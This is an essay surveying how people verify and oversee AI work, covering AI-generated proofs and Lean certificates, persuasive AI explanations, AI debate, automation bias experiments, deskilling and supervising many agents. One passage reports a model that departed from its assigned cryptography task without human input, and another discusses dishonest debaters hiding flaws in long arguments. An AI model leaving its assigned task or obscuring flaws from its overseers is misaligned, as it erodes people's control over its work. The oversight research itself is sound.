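A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the smallest total length that connects every point in a network, such as the least cable needed to join a group of towns. In 1992 Dixon, Rauch and Tarjan published a way to check whether a proposed tree is minimal in linear time (time proportional to the size of the network). A method for finding the tree in linear time without random choices came only in 2026.

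3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. If someone offers three such numbers, a reviewer can check them by adding. A claim that no such three exist is harder to check, but a suitable proof helps. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, cite a method for checking such a proof in about n^1.5 steps, while the textbook algorithm for solving the problem takes about n². For a million numbers, that is roughly a billion steps instead of a trillion.

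Checking an answer can be about as hard as computing it if the answer comes without supporting evidence. Suppose one table lists the cost of travelling from each town to each depot, and a second lists the cost from each depot to each town. A machine then supplies a third table with the cheapest trip through any depot for every pair of towns. Alman and Vassilevska Williams list checking this third table among the problems equivalent to computing it, meaning that a substantially faster method for one would give a substantially faster method for the other.

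Sometimes even good evidence is hard to supply. In a satisfiability problem, the task is to set variables to true or false so that every condition on a list holds. A proposed solution is easy to check. But according to Alman and Vassilevska Williams, the best known deterministic ways of checking a claim that no solution exists were no faster than solving the problem from scratch, although a checker that may use random numbers can be much faster.

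Outside mathematics there may be no proof to check. In *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, the computer scientist Sahai (2026) imagines an AI system that proposes a huge fusion power plant based on principles no human had thought of. The design might come with mathematical guarantees of safety, but a theorem holds only within a model. Before approving construction, people would have to understand that model, the experiments behind it and how wrong it might be. Sahai sees no reason for people to repeat work that an AI can do more reliably, including proving the guarantees. People would instead decide whether the guarantees apply to the real plant.

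### AI-generated proofs in 2026

Mathematics is a favourable case for human review because a proof contains the evidence for its conclusion and because readers can usually take as long as they need.

Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted the linear-time algorithm for minimum spanning trees on 23 November 2026. The previous best method without random choices was extremely close to linear, but closing the gap had been a major open problem for decades. Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that the three researchers wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically OpenAI's 6.2 Astra. Their own work was to verify the argument, then simplify and clarify it.

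The 3SUM result came from an Anthropic employee's use of an internal model to investigate open problems in the theory of cryptography. The model's task was to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions that relied on a certain problem being hard. The model instead found a fast algorithm for that problem, in a session of 16 million output tokens (word fragments) with no human input.

The algorithm multiplies two large tables of numbers when only some entries of the result are wanted. It repeatedly breaks the multiplication into smaller ones and skips any that would contribute only to unwanted entries. Most of the proof shows that this skips enough work. Reductions, which turn one problem into another, then extend the saving to 3SUM and to finding the shortest path between every pair of points in a network.

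Anthropic showed the algorithm to Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams in September 2026, who had earlier tried similar ideas with other algebraic identities and failed. They rewrote the argument for readers outside the specialty, replaced a new reduction with known ones, and extended the algorithm to disprove three more conjectures. They left out slightly faster versions because these were much more complicated.

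After the paper was finished, an Anthropic model certified its main results in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel checks whether each step follows from the rules, so it doesn't matter whether a person or an AI wrote the steps. Someone still has to read the definitions and the final statement, because a valid proof of the wrong statement would also pass.

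This leaves people much less to read, but still something. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) discusses an OpenAI paper that refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, a standard assumption about how slowly any algorithm must solve 3-SAT, a basic satisfiability problem. The Lean proof establishes a slightly weaker bound on running time than the paper states. The difference does not affect the refutation, but a reader has to compare the two statements to know that.

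Four days after the release, only 42% of OpenAI's 372 problems had complete Lean certificates, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). Nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By then three proofs had been withdrawn and 14 others had needed repairs, which the paper calls normal for mathematics at the frontier.

### What verification lets people change

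Verification gives people roughly the influence of a good referee. If Alman and Vassilevska Williams had found a fatal mistake in the 3SUM result, they could have kept a false claim out of the literature, or at least out of their own paper. They could not have blocked the result just because they disliked it, since the problem would still have a faster algorithm and Anthropic could have shown it to someone else.

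They had more influence over the exposition, the extensions and the choice of simplicity over speed. Whether a theorem is true should not depend on anyone's wishes, so it would be odd to count a lack of control over that as lost influence. But people can lose control over which questions get attention and what happens to the answers. Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, includes choosing the problem, reformulating it and creating concepts among the human contributions that deserve credit. In the 3SUM case, people only partly chose the problem, since the model had departed from its assigned task.

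Verification can also involve less understanding than the word suggests. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), recommendations from a group of mathematicians that advises on such releases, describes the traditional norm that authors should understand their argument, check it themselves and take full responsibility for it. An AI can now produce arguments that the person who prompted it can neither understand nor verify. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), a refutation of the exponential-time hypothesis, appeared on a website that labels papers by how well people understand them, where it was labelled "some parts".

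People can catch up with machine work, as two computer scientists did when they posted simpler versions of the exponential-time refutation within days. But Sahai expects that understanding important AI ideas will take whole research groups, each working for a term or a year with help from AI, so he wants many more mathematicians. A delay does little harm with the 3SUM algorithm, because the algorithm may be impractical in its current form, but a delay would matter far more if somebody were waiting to build the power plant.

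### Explanations that persuade

When people cannot fully check an AI's work, having the AI explain itself may not help them judge it. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) tested people on judging the sentiment of reviews and answering law-school admission questions, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Working with the AI often improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

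*The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment in the 2024 Global Health Equity Challenge, a competition run by MIT Solve, which funds projects with a social purpose. The 228 evaluators, 72 of them experts, decided which of 48 proposals should pass the first round. They worked alone, with a pass-or-fail recommendation from the language model GPT-4, or with a recommendation and a written rationale for it.

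Evaluators who had AI help, with or without a rationale, were 9 percentage points more likely to fail a proposal than those working alone. The rationale made no significant difference on objective criteria. On subjective criteria, evaluators followed the AI 12 points more often when it gave a rationale, and experts were affected about as much as everyone else.

More agreement is not necessarily bad, since the AI could have been right. But in a later version of the study, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), Lane and colleagues found that evaluators given rationales followed the AI more often but made no better decisions than those given recommendations alone. They also report signs that rationales led evaluators to reject more proposals that were unconventional but had high potential.

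These rationales may not be the model's actual reasons. GPT-4 generated them as plausible text, just as it generated the recommendation, and Lane and colleagues warn against treating them as insight into its inner workings. An evaluator who reads one may feel that they understand why the machine reached its verdict when they have only read an argument for it. Because the criteria were subjective, evaluators also had little to check the argument against.

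Some evidence suggests that explanations can help people resist an AI. In Lane and colleagues' experiment, evaluators who clicked more on the AI's objective reasons for failing a proposal overrode the AI more often, especially when they had a rationale. This is only a correlation, and evaluators who already doubted the AI may have clicked more.

Chan's lending experiment is better evidence. Participants were more likely to override the AI's profit-maximising recommendation when an explanation showed that it penalised borrowers for race or sex. The recommendation was objectionable rather than wrong about profit, so the experiment does not show that explanations help people find factual errors. In a second experiment, explanations did improve accuracy when they complemented participants' private information. That makes sense, since a reviewer who has information the machine lacks can see where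 its reasoning leaves that information out.

About 80% of participants chose to see the AI's risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see explanations, according to Harvard's D^3 Institute. Those who earned more when loans were repaid were especially likely to avoid explanations, which Chan interprets as wilful ignorance. If a company pays reviewers for the outcome that the AI maximises, offering explanations may change very little.

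### Using AI to check AI

Experts already use AI to read proofs they would struggle to read alone. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked for years towards proving the Unique Games Conjecture, found OpenAI's paper impossible to read without AI help. She asked Astra what one part of the construction achieved, and it assembled the answer from claims scattered through the paper.

David Harvey, who helped discover the previous fastest method for integer multiplication, had long discussions with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 to understand another company's AI-generated algorithm. In *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* (Harvey, 2026), he concluded that the new result was plausible but said he had not checked most of the details.

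In debate, a more formal arrangement, two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge who knows less than they do, in the hope that each will expose the other's mistakes. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) tested this with questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time with debate and 60% without help. The debaters could quote the story, and software marked which quotations were genuine, so judges had some facts that did not depend on either debater's honesty.

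*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) tested debate on more kinds of task, with weaker AI models as judges. Judges did better with debate than with a single AI adviser that had to argue for a randomly assigned answer. Compared with judges answering without help, debate clearly helped when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not, but results on other tasks were mixed. Debate seems better at giving judges facts they lack than at making up for their limited ability.

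*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reports a newer experiment in which people judged claims about COVID-19. They were about 10% more accurate after an AI debate than after hearing one AI adviser. This is encouraging because the participants already held strong beliefs, unlike readers of an unfamiliar story.

A dishonest debater might still win with an argument so long that nobody can find its flaw. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) prove that an honest debater can win without much more computing power than its opponent, under certain assumptions about the stability of the argument. The theorem is about idealised debaters and does not show that human judges would follow the exchange.

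### Moving trust to another machine

AI-assisted checking may only move a person's trust from one machine to another. The mathematician Najib Idrissi (2026) describes this problem from experience in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*. He gives a promising argument to two or three other models, asks them to find what is wrong with it, and then reads it critically himself. He does not treat the models' agreement as conclusive, because their errors are not independent.

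Checking an argument with several models helps most when their failures are independent. Suppose each of three models misses 10% of flawed arguments. If their failures were independent, only 0.1% of flawed arguments would get past all three. If they all missed the same ones, three models would be no better than one. Models trained on similar text probably fall somewhere in between, and a reviewer can't easily tell where.

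The objection is weaker when the second machine is easier to trust than the first. Lean's kernel is small and follows fixed rules that people can inspect, so they can accept a formal proof written by an AI without trusting the AI. They still have to trust the kernel and their own reading of the statement being proved, but that is much better than trusting 16 million tokens of a model's work.

AI critics fall short of this. If a model objects that a proof divides by zero on line 14, a mathematician can check that line without having to trust the model, but if the model finds no fault, the mathematician has nothing equivalent to check. The critic helps with the errors it names, but the person still depends on it for the ones it misses. Idrissi's final reading reduces that dependence only to the extent that he could have found the remaining errors himself.

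### Loss of skill

People may lose that ability over time. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* makes the general argument that people stay competent to oversee a system by practising the work, and that using the system takes that practice away. A lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts may gradually get worse at noticing what a contract has left out. Their detection rate would then fall even if their authority and available time stayed the same.

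The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using AI to detect growths at the end of 2021. They compared 795 examinations from the three months before with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

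If lost skill explains the whole fall, experienced doctors lost that skill quickly. But the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so anything else that changed between the two periods could have contributed to the fall. The total number of examinations, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may find less. The patients may also have been different.

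In the same study, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations they did with AI, still below the 28.4% they found before it was introduced. This also suggests that something besides skill had changed. Unless the tool made doctors worse while they used it, a change in patients or workload is a natural explanation for part of the fall. A stronger design would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months, then test both groups without it on the same recorded examinations.

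The World Economic Forum article recommends that institutions require regular practice without the AI, as pilots practice flying without the autopilot. Where the AI improves results, practicing on real cases would give some patients or clients worse service. Using recorded cases with known answers would avoid this problem and let an employer measure whether its reviewers can still find the errors it relies on them to catch.

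## Why human reviewers accept machine errors

A reviewer who has the time, skill and authority to overrule a machine may still let through a mistake that they would have avoided working alone. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or on the absence of a warning, instead of checking for oneself. This bias, which the EU's AI Act mentions by name, can make review ineffective even when people look at every decision.

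### Omission and commission

Automation bias leads to errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, as the Citigroup team did when its software hid most of its alerts. It also leads to errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, as when a programmer approves a dangerous command proposed by a coding agent.

A reviewer who receives wrong advice has a specific claim to check, but to avoid an error of omission, they have to search everything the machine passed over, with no clue where to start. Most of the recent experiments test errors of commission, probably because researchers can easily give people wrong advice and count how often they follow it.

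### Attention and rare errors

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the earlier experiments and attributed both kinds of error largely to how people allocate attention. They linked automation bias to complacency, in which an operator stops monitoring an automated system closely enough. Complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. It affects both novices and experts, and simple practice does not eliminate it. Parasuraman and Manzey also concluded that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions cannot prevent it.

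On this account, reviewers who have learned that a machine is usually right have a good reason to direct their limited attention elsewhere. They may therefore accept its errors without being lazy or gullible.

Suppose a careful check takes two minutes and never misses an error. A reviewer will find an error about every 20 minutes if the machine is wrong in one case out of ten, but only about every 33 hours if it is wrong in one case out of a thousand. Making a machine more reliable makes its remaining errors harder to catch, because reviewers get less reward for looking and less practice at recognising errors.

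### Teachers and a wrong mark

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested whether reviewers would still defer to a suggestion when it was easy to check. The researchers showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10 and a checklist showing which of the five answers were correct, so a teacher could work out the fair mark by counting. For some teachers, four answers were correct, so the fair mark was 8 and the suggestion was too harsh. For the others, only one was correct, so the fair mark was 2 and the suggestion was too lenient. The researchers randomly told each teacher that the suggestion came from either a colleague or an AI.

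Each teacher then gave a mark of their own, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one:

gap = |teacher's mark − fair mark|

When the suggestion was too harsh, the average gap was 1.38 points with the colleague label and 1.58 with the AI label. After adjustment for differences between teachers, the AI label widened the gap by an estimated 0.30 points, or 22% of the gap under the colleague label. When the suggestion was too lenient, the gap was 1.93 points with the colleague label and 1.81 with the AI label. This difference was not statistically significant, but the confidence interval was wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. An analysis of both groups together found that the label's effect depended on the direction of the error.

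The AI label may matter less than how much of the error teachers left in place without it. A teacher who left the mark at 5 would have had a gap of 3, so teachers reviewing a colleague's harsh mark left nearly half of the error in place, even though they had the answer more or less in front of them. The AI label made this somewhat worse. But no group marked the same work without seeing a suggestion, so some of the gap may reflect teachers' own views about how to award marks.

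Megalokonomou told Monash Business School (2026) that the asymmetry arises because people read an AI's strictness as competence. The evidence for this is mixed. Teachers who rated the AI's ability more highly left more of the harsh error in place, but on average teachers rated the AI's ability below a colleague's, even when the mark was harsh. They also gave these ratings after marking, so the ratings may partly be a way of justifying what they had already done.

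The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or considered themselves good with technology. The differences between groups are uncertain, but they don't support the idea that people who are comfortable with AI supervise it better.

### Checking an AI's figures

In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2026), 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Each participant accepted or rejected one value for each of ten tables. The researchers had written the values themselves and made some wrong on purpose. They scored only the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong value.

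Participants handled about two-thirds of these correctly, but their accuracy varied widely with the kind of mistake. They caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, about 77% of those where the value came from the wrong year or category, and only 31% of those that required applying the rules for what counts as a company's emissions. Only 21% accepted one correct value that looked wrong to anyone who did not know that there are two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity. In these cases, a lack of understanding seems to have been as much of a problem as deference. Participants spent about as long on wrong values as on correct ones, 54 and 55 seconds on average.

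Beck and colleagues varied several features of the task:

- Half of the participants had to type in the right value whenever they rejected one. They made fewer objections, so they missed more errors, but they also rejected fewer correct values. Their accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others, and a fuller statistical model found no difference.
- Half were offered a bonus of £0.75 if they finished in the most accurate tenth. This made no meaningful difference.
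- The first three values were either all right or all wrong. This made no meaningful difference either, which suggests that people do not form a lasting view of a machine from three cases.

The first result is relevant to any system where reviewers can approve with one click but must write a paragraph to object. Whoever designs the form influences how often reviewers object, but not how well they can tell good outputs from bad ones.

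A week before the task, some participants answered a survey about AI and automation. Those with less favourable attitudes were more accurate in the task because they missed fewer errors, although they also rejected more correct values. This result is a correlation, based on only the 1,230 participants who took the survey. It also depends on the experiment's error rate, because suspicion helps when four out of seven values are wrong but could do more harm than good when the machine is nearly always right.

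### Does expertise help?

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested automation bias by asking 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks, with suggestions from what they were told was an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every experience level graded about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists graded about 20% correctly, moderately experienced ones 25% and very experienced ones 46%.

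Experience helped, but even the experts did far worse when the AI's suggestion was wrong. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (2024), a statement by five radiology societies, cites the experiment as evidence that automation bias can interfere with oversight. However, an AI that is wrong 30% of the time would be a poor clinical tool, and radiologists who used one every day might learn to distrust it.

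Experts did better in a smaller study. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, on 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. On some scans, the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there. Inexperienced readers called 63% of these scans unremarkable without AI, but only 23% with it. The share fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers. With only 30 readings per group in each condition, this is weak evidence that expertise protects readers completely.

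Medical training may also help less when doctors judge a series of outcomes instead of an image. In experiments led by the psychologist Aranzazu Viñas, an AI classified patients by how sensitive they were to a treatment, and doctors judged whether the treatment worked. DHInsights (2026) reports that in one experiment, the doctors did not notice that patients recovered equally often with and without the treatment. They seemed no better than laypeople at identifying the AI's classification errors.

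### When people reject good advice

People also ignore machines that they ought to follow. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) called this algorithm aversion and found that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to rely on it, even when it was more accurate than the human alternative. People seem to lose more trust in a machine than in a person after seeing a similar mistake.

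Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) similarly found, in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, that giving professional radiologists an AI's predictions did not improve their average performance, while giving them contextual information about the patient did. The radiologists put too little weight on the AI's predictions. They also treated those predictions as independent of their own information, although a radiologist and an AI may both be reacting to the same shadow on an X-ray. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless people can correct these mistakes, hospitals should usually give a case to either a radiologist or the AI, rather than to a radiologist assisted by the AI.

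Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested for automation bias in three experiments in the Netherlands and did not find it. Participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. Participants in the second experiment did show selective adherence, which means following advice when it fits what one already believes. They followed advice more often when it matched stereotypes about a group, whether it came from an algorithm or a person. The civil servants in the third experiment did not show this pattern. A recent national scandal over discriminatory fraud checks on childcare benefits may have made them more careful.

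Selective adherence could make a system with human review less fair than the algorithm alone. Suppose an algorithm flags benefit claims for fraud and makes mistakes equally often for immigrants and non-immigrants. If an official carefully checks the flags against non-immigrants but accepts those against immigrants, only mistakes against non-immigrants get corrected. The official has real influence on those cases, but immigrants now suffer most of the remaining mistakes.

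These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a reviewer who cannot tell wrong outputs from correct ones can both accept too many wrong ones and reject too many correct ones. Automation bias and aversion also describe how readily a person objects, which can depend on whether the machine's past mistakes were visible.

### When overruling adds errors

Whether more objections would help depends on how often the machine is wrong. Suppose 20 of its 1,000 outputs are wrong. A reviewer checks them all, corrects 10 of the errors, and wrongly overturns 5% of the 980 correct outputs, or 49. That leaves 59 wrong outputs, almost three times as many as before.

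The reviewer in this example has plenty of influence over individual decisions, and the network would be more accurate without it. In general, if a share p of the outputs is wrong, the reviewer detects a share d of those, and the reviewer wrongly overturns a share f of the correct ones, review reduces the number of errors only if

p × d > (1 − p) × f

If the machine gets 2% of its outputs wrong and the reviewer catches half of those errors, the reviewer must spoil fewer than about 1% of the correct outputs to do more good than harm. If the machine had got 200 outputs wrong instead of 20, the same reviewer would have fixed 100 and spoiled 40, which would have clearly improved the results. A reviewer who was useful can therefore become harmful, without working any differently, after an upgrade that reduces the machine's errors.

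Counting errors equally is often a mistake, however. Missing a cancer is much worse than calling a healthy woman back for another test. In the example, review would still be worthwhile if each error it fixed was more than 4.9 times as harmful as each one it introduced.

An intervention that only changes how often people object moves d and f in the same direction. Having to type a correction seems to have lowered both in the emissions experiment, where people missed more errors and made fewer false objections. A better remedy would raise d without raising f.

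### Warnings

Telling people that an AI makes mistakes takes little effort, and Vicente and Matute (2026) tested such warnings in three experiments in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*. Participants played clinicians who diagnosed an invented disease by judging whether dark or light cells were more common in pictures of tissue. For the first 60 pictures, they saw an AI's recommendation, which was wrong for 10 pictures, all of one type. They then classified 25 more pictures without the AI.

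The first experiment used 175 students. Some read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some that 80% were correct, and the rest received no figure. The second and third experiments, with 198 and 243 people recruited online, used a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes. The third also had a group that never received recommendations. On the pictures with wrong advice, participants made these shares of errors while the AI was on:

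| | Told about AI errors | Not told | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 13% (told "20% wrong"), 20% (told "80% correct") | 29% | – |
| Experiment 2 | 17% | about 30% | – |
| Experiment 3 | 32% | 35% | 4% |

The warnings seemed to help in the first two experiments, although in the first the clearest difference appeared only in the second half of the assisted pictures. Students who had not been told an error rate followed the wrong advice more as they went on, while those told that 20% of the advice was wrong stayed cautious. The warning did not make students noticeably worse on pictures with correct advice, so it seems to have done more than make them reject advice in general.

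In the third experiment, the warning made almost no difference while the AI was on. Both groups with AI made about eight times as many errors on these pictures as people working alone, who found them easy. This is strong evidence that the wrong advice caused most of the mistakes.

After the AI was switched off, error rates on the same type of picture were 15% for the warned group, 24% for the unwarned group and 6% for the group that had never used it. Some people had apparently learned the AI's mistake and kept making it. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning reduced this carry-over, because only the unwarned group made significantly more errors than the group that had never used the AI. But that conclusion depends on comparing the warned and unwarned groups directly, and they did not differ significantly from each other.

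In the third experiment, more than 80% of participants with AI noticed that it made mistakes, and those who noticed estimated its error rate at about 20%, close to the true 16.7%. In the first, the students who had received no figure gave the most accurate estimate and still followed the wrong advice most often. A reviewer can know how often a machine is wrong without knowing which outputs are wrong. Megalokonomou, in whose study teachers had the right answer in front of them, also thinks that telling people AI can be wrong is not enough. She and her colleagues are developing training that shows teachers when their own judgement is likely to fail.

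### Judging first and being made to think

If a machine's suggestion sways reviewers, an obvious remedy is to have them record their own judgement before they see it. This also guards against errors of omission, because reviewers have to search the whole case before learning what the machine flagged. But it takes as much human time as doing the work without AI, which removes one of the main reasons for using AI.

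*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether veterinary radiologists respond differently to an AI's findings if they record a provisional judgement before seeing them. Those who did so agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, so by the standard above they were no better at telling its errors from its correct findings.

People can also give up a judgement they have already recorded. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiologists in training graded mammograms, saw an AI's assessment and could then revise their grade or their confidence in it. When they changed a grade, they sometimes said the AI had drawn attention to something they had overlooked, and about as often that they trusted it more than their first judgement. When they changed only their confidence, trust in the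 AI was the main reason. A hospital wants a second opinion to draw attention to what was overlooked, but a radiologist who becomes more confident because the AI agrees has not learned anything new about the image.

Other designs force people to think before they accept advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared several of these with ordinary AI explanations, which can raise agreement without improving decisions. The designs included making people decide first, wait for the recommendation or click to request it. Among 199 participants, they reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, which is a problem for a company that wants its staff to keep using them. The experiment also lasted only one session, so it cannot show whether people would learn to click through a prompt after a thousand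 cases.

### Letting AI sort the cases

An organisation can use AI to decide where people focus their attention, instead of trying to make them equally attentive to everything. The largest test of this so far is the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard double reading or to reading with AI support.

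In the AI group, software gave each examination a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. The AI also helped radiologists detect suspicious findings, but radiologists still made the decisions.

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, gives the trial's detection rates and reports that AI support cut the reading workload by 44%. In January, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the main outcome, the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years.

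| | With AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval-cancer rate was 12% lower with AI support, but the confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial does not show that AI support reduces interval cancers. The researchers had decided beforehand to call AI support no worse if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and the result met that standard by a small margin. Sensitivity (d in the terms used above) was higher with AI support by a statistically significant amount, without an increase in false alarms (f).

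This is much better than the laboratory experiments would suggest, and better than Agarwal and colleagues' advice against AI-assisted radiologists would imply. One reason may be that those experiments deliberately supplied wrong advice, or measured people's mistakes in combining information, whereas MASAI measured the net effect of a good system in ordinary use. Because the trial compared two complete arrangements, it cannot separate the benefit of sorting from that of the detection support. These results also don't show how often radiologists followed the AI when it was wrong. They may well have had some automation bias that did less harm than the AI's help did good.

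Sorting also changes how rare cancers are in each pile. *Performance across different versions* found that, in a separate set of past examinations, the software version used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening detected. Suppose 10,000 examinations include 60 detectable cancers, and the top score goes to 1,000 examinations containing 52 of them. Radiologists reading that pile would see a cancer in about one in 19 examinations, compared with one in 167 before sorting. The other 9,000 would contain eight cancers, or one in 1,125. A single radiologist reads the lower-scoring pile, knowing that the AI has rated each case unlikely to be cancer. Errors of omission should be most common under these conditions.

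The trial's overall results suggest that this harm was smaller than the benefit, at least with this software and these radiologists. A newer version of the software gave the top score to 93.5% of detected cancers, which would leave even fewer cancers in the low-scoring group and make each one harder for a tired reader to notice. A screening programme could measure the problem by adding a few images with known cancers to that group and counting how many the radiologists find.

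England began recruiting for a larger trial in November 2026. The £10 million trial will test AI tools in breast screening with nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The Royal College of Radiologists, in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, welcomed the trial but warned that the technology would not remove the immediate need for more radiologists.

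## One person supervising many AI agents

A radiologist with an AI assistant still reads one examination at a time, but a programmer with several coding agents has to divide attention among machines that work by themselves for a while and then need help, sometimes all at once. Robotics researchers have studied this problem for more than twenty years and use the term "fan-out" for the number of machines that one person can manage.

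### Fan-out

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), measured a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, the time it can work acceptably while its operator ignores it. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to get it back on course. The usual formula combines the two:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose an agent can safely run for 20 minutes and then needs five minutes of attention. While it runs, its supervisor has time to deal with four others, so the fan-out is 20/5 + 1 = 5.

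This is a best case, in which the supervisor never rests and no agent ever waits. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added waiting time to the denominator:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each agent waits five minutes for attention, the fan-out falls from five to 20/(5 + 5) + 1 = 3.

Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated drones and measured how long the drones waited for the operator. Some drones waited because the operator was busy with another one. But most of the waiting time, 63% in the easier sessions and 72% in the harder ones, occurred because the operator had not noticed that a drone needed anything. Including waiting time cut the predicted fan-out, the number of drones one person can supervise, by between 36% and 67%, depending on how the software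 helped the operator.

The 36% cut was for the most automated version, in which the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Another version warned operators of busy periods and suggested schedule changes. Those operators became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones. Only three people used each version, so comparisons between them are rough.

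Interaction time also depends on the number of machines. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out* (2004), divide it into choosing which robot needs attention, recalling what that robot was doing, solving its problem and giving the command. Choosing and recalling take longer with more robots. If supervising five agents raised the interaction time from five minutes to seven, the basic formula would give a fan-out of just under four, even without waiting.

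Neglect time is hard to estimate too. Olsen and Wood first measured how long simulated robots could run before they stopped making progress, but operators did not leave them alone that long. They redirected a robot early when they saw it heading for a dead end, or gave it short tasks because they did not trust it with long ones. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, therefore separate how long a robot can manage by itself from how long its operator believes it can. They found that the two most common models overestimate fan-out, and that actual fan-out falls further below the maximum as the gap between these two times grows.

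Trusting a machine too much is worse for human influence than trusting it too little. A supervisor who overrates ten agents can keep them all running without changing anything they do. Olsen and Wood's simulated robots stopped when they hit an obstacle, which at least made the problem visible, but a coding agent that has misunderstood its task may keep producing code.

### One commander and 100 robots

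*Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Wickens, Gosakan and colleagues, 2013) reports that a supervisor gains less from each added vehicle, and that adding more eventually seems to reduce what the supervisor achieves. However, one person has commanded about 100 robots in the field.

*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) reports on exercises that DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran at an army training site in November 2021. A commander in a virtual-reality headset, out of sight of the robots, sent flying and wheeled machines to search a mock town. On the main test days the swarm had between 81 and 93 physical robots, plus at least 30 simulated ones. Adams and colleagues estimated the commander's workload every few seconds from heart rate, breathing, speech and other measurements. Only 3.2% of 12,181 estimates exceeded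 the overload threshold.

Before each mission, the team wrote a plan with several phases, and the commander started each phase when conditions seemed right instead of steering 100 machines individually. The commander could also order a tactic, such as surveying a building, and let software pick suitable robots nearby. In one mission, the display showed six groups setting out, which is much closer than 100 to the numbers in the fan-out experiments.

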